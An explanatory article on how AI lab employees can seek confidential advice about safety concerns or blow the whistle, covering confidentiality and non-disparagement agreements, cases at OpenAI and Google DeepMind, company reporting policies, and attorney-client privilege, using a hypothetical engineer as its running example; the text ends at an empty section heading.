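# Whistleblowing and confidential advice-seeking by AI lab employees

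## What separates asking for advice from blowing the whistle

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. An employee seeking advice, usually at an earlier stage, asks someone in private how to judge or handle a concern, without asking that person to act against the employer. The difference matters at companies that build advanced AI systems because employees can lose their jobs or be sued over the wrong kind of conversation, and those with a safety concern often have no obvious person to ask.

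Ana is a hypothetical engineer at an AI lab in California. Her company has just published the safety report for a new model, and it omits an internal test result that worried her. The omission may be illegal or hide a real danger. It may also be normal, since a lab runs more tests on a model than a readable report could include. Ana does not know which, and she wants to talk to someone before she acts.

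Suppose an AI lab employee notices that a worrying evaluation result has disappeared. A colleague on the evaluation team may know why, and a friend outside the company would at least listen. A lawyer could explain what her contract and the law allow. An outside expert, such as an academic who designs similar tests, could tell her whether the result means what she fears. A regulator might have the power to demand the missing data, and a journalist could publish it. Her legal position would depend heavily on which of the six she spoke to, even if she began each conversation with the same sentence.

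### Judging a concern and reporting it

The usual definition of whistleblowing comes from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which defines it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations "that may be able to effect action". The practice need not be a crime. The listener can be inside the company but must have some power to act on the disclosure.

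Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. The employee decides whether the practice is wrongful, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, and whether to punish the employee. Ana is still making the first decision. Near and Miceli expected people to call a practice wrongful more readily when the evidence is unambiguous, and Ana's evidence is ambiguous. She wants an adviser to help her judge the evidence, which is different from asking a regulator to investigate.

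They also argued that every case runs through these decisions in the same order. Later research makes that doubtful. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied 868 cases from a British advice line and found that people generally raised a concern two or even three times inside the organisation before going outside, if they went outside at all. They also describe an earlier American study, by Rothschild and Miethe, of more than 200 whistleblowers, many of whom became whistleblowers more or less by accident. These employees told a manager about a problem, expected the manager to fix it, and became whistleblowers in earnest only after management retaliated. People who call an advice line or agree to such interviews have probably had a worse time than most, so Ana cannot judge from these studies how likely this is, but she can see how it happens. She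 may innocently ask her manager why the result is missing, and the manager, who has the power to act, may hear an accusation.

Some institutions try to keep asking for advice separate from blowing the whistle. Public Concern at Work (PCaW), the charity behind the British advice line, neither regulates nor investigates companies. PCaW's *Whistleblowing the inside story* describes its callers as people who have seen malpractice and are unsure whether or how to raise it. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority both advises and investigates, but in separate departments. *How to Listen and Talk to the Potential Whistleblower* (Ritfeld, 2025) explains that these departments may not discuss a case with each other unless the person concerned consents in writing. Ritfeld adds that not everyone who asks for advice turns out to be a whistleblower, and that the adviser often cannot tell at the start.

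### Why good intentions are not enough

Ana means her employer no harm, but that probably makes no difference under her contract. Lab employees normally sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to pass on any of the employer's information that the agreement defines as confidential.

In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying its secrets before a planned move to OpenAI. The case is not about whistleblowing, but xAI's *Complaint* (2025) quotes from the agreement that every xAI employee must sign. The agreement's definition of confidential information covers "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to the company, including any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Employees may not disclose it, during the job or after, unless their work requires it or an officer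 of the company has expressly authorised it. None of the quoted terms makes an exception for employees who only want advice.

Suppose Ana's agreement reads the same way. If she describes the missing result to her friend and asks whether leaving it out is normal, she breaches the contract as written, just as she would by describing it to a reporter. The harm to the company would be very different in the two cases, and so would its willingness to sue her. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that a court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even where the suit would fail. It is less clear how much that possible defence against enforcement would help someone who has not decided whether to blow the whistle.

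### Four questions to ask of any conversation

Asking who hears the conversation, what it reveals, for what purpose, and with whose authority is a better guide than asking what the employee intended.

The recipient of a disclosure matters most in the law on retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other harm that an employer inflicts on someone for raising a concern. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids retaliation, usually because of its content and its recipient. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy paper, distinguishes disclosures to the employer, disclosures to a government body, and public disclosures, which include disclosures to anyone else. Under that scheme, telling her oldest friend would put Ana in the same category as telling the press. Under a separate rule, attorney–client privilege, a court cannot normally force a client or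 lawyer to reveal what they told each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice, though the rule has limits. Because protection can depend on the recipient, Ana may be safer making a full accusation to the right official than asking a knowledgeable acquaintance a tentative question.

Ana might reveal nothing, or she might reveal the company's most valuable property. Trade secrets are a much narrower category than confidential information. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sets out three requirements. The information must not be generally known or easy to find out by proper means, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. Facts that an employee has memorised can qualify, so Ana could reveal a trade secret even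 if she leaves the documents at the office. Her general engineering skills don't qualify. The missing test result is almost certainly confidential, but it is harder to judge whether it is a trade secret, because its secrecy may protect the lab's reputation more than any advantage over rivals. The technical details that explain the result would qualify more easily.

She can also ask an abstracted question, one worded so that it doesn't reveal confidential facts, her identity or her employer. For example, anybody might ask, "How do labs usually decide which test results go into a safety report?" But the answer may not help her much, because an expert who hasn't heard the result cannot tell her whether omitting it is serious.

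An employee's purpose matters in distinguishing advice-seeking from whistleblowing. It also matters for legal privilege, which covers a request for legal advice but not gossip with a friend who happens to be a lawyer. It may matter little to an employer who thinks an employee has mishandled sensitive information. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, one of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

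That dispute is partly about authority to share information. Under terms like xAI's, an employee may share confidential information with an outsider if the work requires it or an officer has agreed. A team leader's informal approval may not meet either condition. If Ana's job includes regular calls with an outside evaluator, she has permission to discuss some things with them, and she would do well to find out exactly which.

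Even careful answers to all four questions do not make Ana's job safe. Section 2922 of the California Labor Code lets either side end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice, an arrangement called at-will employment. Her employer can therefore dismiss her without proving that she broke her contract, as long as its reason is not one that another law forbids. Many things she might do neither breach her contract nor count as protected disclosures, and she can lose her job over them even though she has done nothing wrong.

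### Why the need is greater at AI labs

Ana's doubts are harder to settle than most employees', partly because she has few legal standards to judge them by. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical close to her case. A routine internal evaluation shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks once a user bypasses its safeguards. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold could not say with confidence that this was illegal.

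In September 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that includes protections for whistleblowers. But its category of "catastrophic risk" is narrow. The labour-law blog OnLabor explains that the harm must come from a limited class of behaviours, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. So Ana may need a technical opinion on what her test result implies before a lawyer can tell her whether that part of the law covers it.

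Few people can give that opinion. Bullock and Arnold argue that often the only people who know enough to identify a model's risks are those who helped build it. Others with comparable experience tend to work for a rival or to have come from one. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI researchers who have spoken publicly about AI risk, both now work at Anthropic, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders. An expert at a competing lab may be the best-qualified adviser Ana could find, but her employer's confidentiality agreement is meant to keep information from competitors.

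Ana could instead ask inside the company, but asking where to take a concern already reveals that she may have one. In AIWI's *Call on AI companies* (2025), one lab insider says they know little about the company's whistleblowing procedures and feel uncomfortable even asking about them. Another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channels. AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish these procedures and gives no figures, so the remarks are evidence that such unease exists, but not of how common it is.

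Laws against retaliation do not help much at this stage either. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that the bills then before Congress would protect a person who had come forward but do nothing for a researcher still deciding whether to do so. The article also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this. Advice could fix that problem if employees felt free to seek it. Beri and Baker (2026), who compiled 30 case studies of whistleblowers from 15 industries, recommend that any government whistleblower programme for AI offer advice to people considering coming forward.

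### The "Right to Warn" letter

Lab employees raised the problem publicly on 4 June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign exit agreements with non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company even when it is based on public facts.

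The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them, and none to tell the public. They saw employees as among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

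The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. The first was not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with an employee's vested pay or shares. The second was to set up a verifiably anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. The third was to support a culture of open criticism, in which employees could also raise concerns with the public as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before publishing such information.

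All of this concerns people who already have a warning to give. The letter contains no request for a right to consult someone privately first, although the independent organisation with relevant expertise could have given such advice too. Ana could have asked it whether her test result was worth worrying about.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that the letter came with few specific allegations, and offered the signatories' own agreements as one possible explanation. Outsiders have no good way to check, because employees with little to reveal would write much the same letter as employees whose contracts forbid them to say more. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff; Google did not respond to reporters, according to AIWI.

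Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, was freer to talk than most. He had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left, at the risk of losing shares he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. That May, he wrote that he was still not completely free to speak because of the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

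## What confidentiality agreements and company policies forbid

Kokotajlo accepted confidentiality terms when he joined and refused a separate exit agreement when he left. Ana has signed only the terms for joining, so those and her company's internal policies determine whom she may consult now. If she resigns, the company may also ask her to sign an exit agreement.

### The clauses of a lab agreement

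AI labs seldom publish their employment contracts, so outsiders learn the wording mostly from lawsuits and leaks. Agreements from the wider tech industry provide some indirect evidence. In 2021 the news site Insider reviewed 36 agreements shared by workers at companies ranging from Facebook, Google and Apple to small start-ups. Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)*, part of a guide for employees considering speaking out, reproduces the findings. People who share their contracts with a reporter may have stricter ones than most, but the findings are consistent with the terms xAI quoted in its lawsuit.

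Agreements usually define confidential information broadly. Insider found that the definition often included personnel matters and information that nobody inside the company had marked as confidential. Some agreements imposed a permanent duty of secrecy. Ana's company has published its safety report, so she may discuss the contents with anyone. She does not have the same freedom to discuss the result it left out, whether or not the file is labeled "confidential." Even saying that something is missing from the report reveals a fact that outsiders don't have.

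The ban on sharing restricts private advice the most, because it rarely exempts conversations with people who promise to keep them confidential. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company's internal rules on reporting problems, lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as an example of misconduct. This can cover a private question to a former professor as well as a leak to the press.

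OpenAI (2026) states that its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". Under its policy, staff may report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first. The policy's examples include Congress, the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) notes that section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code bars employers from having internal policies that prevent whistleblowing.

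Employees can usually also talk to their own lawyer, even where the contract does not mention this exception. The Tech Worker Handbook says that talking to a lawyer about private company matters never breaches an NDA, though it warns that classified government information is different. Federal law supports part of this advice by granting immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to a lawyer in confidence. The handbook also says that NDAs do not bind where the information relates to a crime or is "manifestly in the public interest", but this claim has weaker support. Ana wants advice because she does not know whether her information meets either condition.

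An employee who has chosen the right adviser can still breach clauses on documents. Agreements normally require staff to return company files when they leave and keep no copies. OpenAI's policy also restricts current employees, treating the removal of documents from the company's IT system as theft unless the law protects it. Ana might be entitled to tell a lawyer about the missing result but still break the rules if she first emails herself the test log. She would be safer asking the lawyer what she may copy before she copies anything.

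Every separation agreement that Insider reviewed had a non-disparagement clause. Truth is normally a defence to defamation, but not to breaching such a clause. How much private conversation the clause covers depends on its wording. Asking a friend how labs choose which results to publish disparages nobody, but saying "I think my company buried a bad result" probably disparages the company. If the clause covers statements to any person, it applies even when only one friend heard the remark.

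Equity conditions make speaking out financially riskier without forbidding any particular statement. Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, meaning the employee earns them in stages over several years. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed. A harsher condition lets the company cancel units an employee has already earned.

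Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They do not limit whom Ana may ask for advice, but a dispute over what she said might be heard in private. Companies can also use these clauses to silence people. Transformer reports that after Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, published a book about the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. On stage in London in November 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

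Lawsuits over such clauses seem uncommon. Peter Rukin, a lawyer who represents employees, says in the Tech Worker Handbook that tech companies typically do not sue staff for breaching NDAs, and that in most of his cases the employee sues. Ifeoma Ozoma, also quoted in the handbook, argues that the threat of a lawsuit is enough to deter people, because they fear having to hire a lawyer or losing their current job over time spent giving evidence. Ana is probably more likely to be fired than sued. OpenAI said it parted with the three safety researchers in October 2026 because they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

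### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI faced an unusually severe combination of these terms. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed them in Vox on 17 May, six days after Kokotajlo mentioned in an online comment that he had refused to sign. According to AIWI's case study, those who signed could never criticise the company in public or do anything that might damage its finances or reputation. They also could not disclose the terms or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. News outlets put the amount Kokotajlo risked at between $1.7 million and $2 million. The practice appears to go back to 2017.

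The secrecy clause hid the other clauses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that nobody outside knew about them because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and then could not talk about it. Nobody can be sure that Kokotajlo was the first to refuse, since someone else could have refused and kept quiet. But the clause did make advice harder to get. Departing employees normally ask former colleagues whether they signed and what happened to those who didn't, and former colleagues who had signed would have broken their own agreements by answering.

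OpenAI retreated quickly. Piper later said the company contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity, apologised, and said he had not known the agreements contained such a provision. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the provisions and signed off on them. In a memo to current and former staff, OpenAI promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not a person had signed. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and release former employees from existing clauses, except where the obligation was mutual.

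If the company kept its word about vested units, the condition had worked only as a threat. It is harder to tell how completely OpenAI undid the non-disparagement clauses. According to AIWI, five people have said publicly that the company released them, while an online post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl estimated that more than 500 may have signed. This gap is weak evidence that others are still bound, because most people who are released have no reason to announce it. The exception for mutual agreements is a better reason for doubt, since OpenAI did not say how many there were. The episode also did not change the law, and as the legal publication Lawfare observed, other AI companies remained free to propose similar terms.

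Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them from its standard severance agreements since 1 June, that it would not enforce existing ones, and that people who had signed them were free to say so.

### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. The letter, which became public on 13 July, referred to a formal complaint they had already filed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC about violations of securities law and made them give up any right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint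 with SEC on Illegal NDAs* adds that the non-disparagement clauses contained no exemption for disclosures to the SEC. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer.

The complaint rested mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17. The Tech Worker Handbook quotes the rule's key sentence, which forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to contact SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to any "person", so it covers private companies, as OpenAI was in 2024.

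The SEC brought its first case under the rule in April 2015, against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had required witnesses in some internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from coming forward, but it treated the wording itself as a violation, and KBR paid $130,000.

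Penalties have since grown. In September 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million. Its employment agreements had forbidden staff to disclose confidential information to anyone outside the firm, with no exception for the SEC. To receive deferred pay, departing employees also had to declare that they had filed no complaint with a government agency. The firm was penalized even though it had issued a policy in 2017 telling staff they were free to talk to regulators, because it did not correct the employment agreements until 2019 or the exit documents until 2023.

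OpenAI's case has had no such outcome that is publicly known. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman asking for copies of the revised agreements, the number of times since 2023 that employees had asked for permission to give information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations (Grassley, 2024). Five other senators wrote as well. AIWI reports that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint. The agency does not normally comment on its investigations, so we can't infer from its silence that the agreements were lawful or that it is still looking into them.

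Rule 21F-17 would do little to help Ana get advice. It protects communication with SEC staff about securities violations, and a missing test result might qualify if the company had misled investors about its product's safety. She could take that suspicion to the SEC whatever her contract says, but the rule gives her no right to ask an academic whether it is reasonable.

### Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

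A similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind in late 2026. The Washington Post reported on 3 November that some employees in London had contracts forbidding them to criticise Google, even after leaving. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post had read one of the contracts and spoken to two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

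Staff began checking their contracts after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October over Google's growing involvement in military AI. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for life and had decided to ignore the restriction. Dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. Nobody has said how many contracts contain it.

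Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees. Its contracts for new hires no longer extend the ban beyond the end of the job. A spokesperson said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and pointed to internal channels for concerns. Existing contracts still contain the old wording, which the researchers want Google to delete. One of them said of the clause, which Google might never be able to enforce, that "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (also quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

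The researchers' argument is stronger. Google would lose almost nothing by deleting a clause it says it will not use, while an employee who relies on that assurance has to trust every future management to honour it. Managers could also decide to enforce the clause against one particular critic. If rewriting old contracts takes time, Google could instead send each employee a letter releasing them from the clause.

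Even if the researchers won, they would not be free to discuss everything they know. The disputed clause is a non-disparagement clause, although The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls it an NDA, and ordinary duties of confidentiality are separate. A researcher freed from that clause could call Google's approach to safety reckless, but she could not support the criticism with an unpublished test result or show that result to an outside expert to check whether the criticism was fair.

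### The channels that companies offer

Companies that forbid employees to raise concerns externally generally offer an internal channel for them. OpenAI has the most detailed policy that any leading lab has made public. It published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy grew from three pages in that version to 13 in the January 2026 version.

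Under the newer policy, an employee can report suspected misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, the Compliance team or several other offices. The policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, and OpenAI encourages staff to discuss them first in the ordinary course of research and product launches. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, the employee can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the company reply without learning who sent them. Compliance, which runs the line, reviews safety concerns with subject experts and can pass them to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

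Parts of this policy suit someone as unsure as Ana. Under the policy, staff should report even when they do not know whether what they saw is misconduct. It protects anyone with a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred" or that a safety concern needs more attention, and she could meet that standard without proof. But everyone who can answer her works for the company, and she has to make a report to get an answer, so she cannot get an opinion before deciding whether to report.

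The section of OpenAI's policy on external reporting deals only with authorities such as regulators, the police and Congress. It does not mention an employee's own lawyer, an advice service or an independent expert. OpenAI defines retaliation as punishing people for exercising their rights under the policy, or discouraging them from raising concerns in good faith. An employee who asks an academic for a second opinion is not clearly exercising a right under the policy or raising a concern, so the protection may not apply, and the company could treat the conversation as an unauthorised disclosure.

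AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives the new version a mixed review. AIWI judged that the revision fully or partly met eight of the 13 recommendations it had sent OpenAI on the 2024 policy, though OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when it received them. AIWI's largest remaining doubt is whether the promise not to retaliate is binding, because a company policy does not usually create legal rights unless it says so, and the at-will terms in American contracts tend to override it. AIWI also found no way to appeal and could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department and the executives. It recommends that insiders consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally.

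Anthropic has published less. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says the published policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic commits to safety measures as its models become more capable. Reports go through an outside company's anonymous reporting tool to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not released. AIWI's account describes no route for getting advice. If Ana worked there, she would not know whether this channel was meant for her until she had worked out whether the scaling policy required the missing result to appear.

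Anthropic has been clearer than its rivals about what its contracts do not forbid. The AI Safety Index, a regular scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives companies up to ten points for stating that their NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. AIWI reports that in the edition current in January 2026, Anthropic received ten points, OpenAI and Google seven each, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies zero. A zero means the company had disclosed no such protection, and its contracts may or may not be more restrictive.

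Whether Google DeepMind has published a whistleblowing policy depends on what counts as one. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company says its policy is public, citing Google's general code of conduct, and adds that "several internal policies" also cover whistleblowing. AIWI lists Google DeepMind, along with xAI and Meta, among the companies that have not published one. AIWI's view seems fairer, since an employee deciding whether to use a reporting channel needs to know its rules.

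Even a well-written policy doesn't settle whether employees should report internally at all. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, urges great caution about internal channels, and AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme in which 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their company. But AIWI also reports that 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had gone to their company first. If most people start internally, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Reporting internally seems to add some risk, but much less than the 95 per cent figure alone implies.

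### The campaign for publication

On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched the "Publish Your Policies" campaign, which calls on every major lab to publish its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI was then the only leading AI company to have done so. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists more than 30 backers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Transparency International. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out the campaign's minimum standard, which is a complete document explaining who and what the policy covers, how to report, how the company investigates, what protection and support people receive, and what rights they have to report externally. AIWI argues that publishing these policies wouldn't put a company at a competitive disadvantage, because they contain no trade secrets.

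Companies have responded unevenly. One, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter, and neither Meta nor Google's parent Alphabet answered Transformer's questions about publishing their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025, which left four of the six companies that AIWI tracks without a published policy. Regulators have also applied mild pressure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives publishing the policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture.

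If the rules were published, an employee like Ana could read them at home, or ask a lawyer to read them, without first asking anyone at work where to find them. It is uncertain how many employees need this. AIWI says that many employees learn too late that their company has a whistleblowing system, but it gives no number. It has developed a survey of AI insiders with Coventry University, which it uses for its own strategy and for research on the field.

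Older figures from the wider tech industry suggest widespread confusion about these contracts. In Insider's review of 36 documents, more than two-thirds of the workers who shared their agreements were not sure what they were forbidden to say, or whether sharing the agreement was itself a breach. In a 2020 poll by Blind, an anonymous message board, nearly 40 per cent of tech workers who had signed NDAs thought the agreements stopped them from discussing "injustices in the workplace". The Tech Worker Handbook points out that in many states they were wrong. Neither group was a random sample, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to take part.

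### What Ana may say, and to whom

Suppose that Ana's contract defines confidential information as broadly as xAI's does and has exceptions like OpenAI's, and that she has not signed a non-disparagement clause.

She can talk most freely to colleagues who already work with the result missing from the safety report. She can ask the evaluation team why it was left out without any confidential information leaving the company. She can also tell her manager or Compliance the whole story, but she will then have raised a concern. Her contract doesn't stop her from going to a government agency either, though the law may not protect her job if she does.

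She can describe the result to her own lawyer and show the lawyer the contract, as long as the purpose is legal advice. She should not copy or move the company's files until the lawyer has told her what she may copy.

Ana's friend, the outside academic and the journalist are all third parties under the contract, so she may tell them only what is already public. She could still hand the academic the published safety report and ask whether it covers the tests that an expert would expect to see. If the academic notices unprompted that a test is missing from the report, Ana has learned something useful without revealing anything. The academic would naturally ask next whether the company ran that test, and Ana would breach her contract by answering.

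She could also ask a company officer for written permission to consult the academic. Under terms like xAI's, that permission would make the conversation legitimate, but she would have to explain why she wanted it.

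## Talking to a lawyer

Under a contract like Ana's, a lawyer is a third party, like her friend and the academic. In the United States she can still tell a lawyer more than she can tell anyone else outside the company, mainly because of attorney–client privilege and the federal immunity for trade secrets. Both protect what Ana says much better than they protect any company files she brings.

### What attorney–client privilege covers

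Privilege applies to a confidential communication between a client and a lawyer when the client's purpose is to get legal advice. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, applied this test in 2025 in *In re FirstEnergy Corporation*, a dispute over legal advice given to an Ohio utility after a bribery scandal. The court held that the company kept the privilege even though it had used the advice to make business decisions. It wrote that it "doesn't matter what a company does with its legal advice", only whether the company sought any (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2025). By the same reasoning, a lab employee's conversation with a lawyer would stay privileged if she used the advice to decide to do nothing, or to look for another job.

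Privilege covers what Ana and her lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If the company sues Ana and its lawyer questions her under oath, she can refuse to reveal what she told her own lawyer about the missing test result. She normally has to answer whether she saw the result or copied the file. Giving a company document to her lawyer does not make it privileged.

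The protection can begin before Ana hires anyone. California's Evidence Code defines a client as a person who consults a lawyer in order to retain one or to get legal advice, so a first consultation counts even if she doesn't hire the lawyer. Professional rules also require the lawyer to keep what she says secret. Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Lawyers* is therefore right that what readers tell a lawyer stays confidential whether or not they hire that lawyer. But the protection requires a real consultation. Sending a long, unsolicited email to a stranger at a law firm may not count as one, and reading a firm's published guide certainly doesn't. Greenwald and Slachetka (2023) warn in *Protecting Confidential Legal Information* that receiving their handbook does not make readers clients.

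The lawyer's firm may also represent Ana's employer, since big law firms often have big technology companies as clients. The handbook suggests asking whether the firm has checked for a conflict of interest. Ana can give her name and her employer's name, say she wants advice about her employment, and hold back the details until the firm has finished checking.

Privilege belongs to the client, so the lawyer cannot give it up without her authority. Ana can give it up herself, and can easily do so by accident. If she forwards her lawyer's email to a colleague, or tells her friend what she told the lawyer, a court may decide that she has waived the privilege for that communication. If the friend sits in on the meeting for moral support, the company may argue that the meeting was never confidential. She can also waive it by relying on the advice in court, for example by arguing that she copied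 a file because her lawyer told her it was legal. She should write to the lawyer from her own phone and account, because a company that monitors its systems can argue that nothing sent through them was private.

Privilege also has an exception for clients who use a lawyer's services to commit or plan a crime or fraud. Clients can still get privileged advice about something they have already done. If Ana emailed herself a test log last week, she can ask a lawyer whether that was illegal. But if she asks for help selling the log to a rival, a court can order the lawyer to testify. California has a further exception where a lawyer reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent a criminal act likely to kill or seriously injure someone. This may not cover an AI safety concern, because releasing a dangerous model may not be a criminal act.

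### The company's lawyers work for the company

Ana can talk to the company's legal department without breaching her contract, and its lawyers know the relevant law and already have access to the company's secrets. But they represent the company. *Upjohn* established that privilege can cover an employee's conversation with the employer's lawyers, and the privilege in that case belonged to the employer. Ana therefore cannot stop the company's executives from finding out what she said, using it when deciding what to do about her, or waiving the privilege by giving it to a regulator. Company lawyers who interview staff in an internal investigation normally explain this at the start, in an Upjohn warning. An employee who hears one should consider asking to pause the interview until she has spoken to her own lawyer.

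The company's privilege also restricts what Ana may tell her own lawyer. Suppose the legal department wrote a memo on whether the safety report had to include the missing result. That memo might be the most useful document in the case, but the employment law firm Outten & Golden warns that the exceptions that let employees discuss confidential information with a lawyer don't cover the employer's own privileged information or classified information (*The Inherent Risks of AI*, 2025, which mainly warns against confiding in chatbots). Ana can safely tell her lawyer that the memo exists and who wrote it. The lawyer can then decide how to handle it without reading it, which reduces the risk that a court will remove the lawyer from the case.

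Companies sometimes claim privilege too freely. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, found that the bank recorded calls without telling the people it called. By his account, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), managers first told him to remove the finding from his audit report. When he refused, they told him to mark the whole report as privileged, because they feared that customers suing the bank could obtain it. That label does not make an ordinary business document privileged. But Ana can't judge which labels are valid, so she should leave that to her lawyer.

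### The federal immunity for trade secrets

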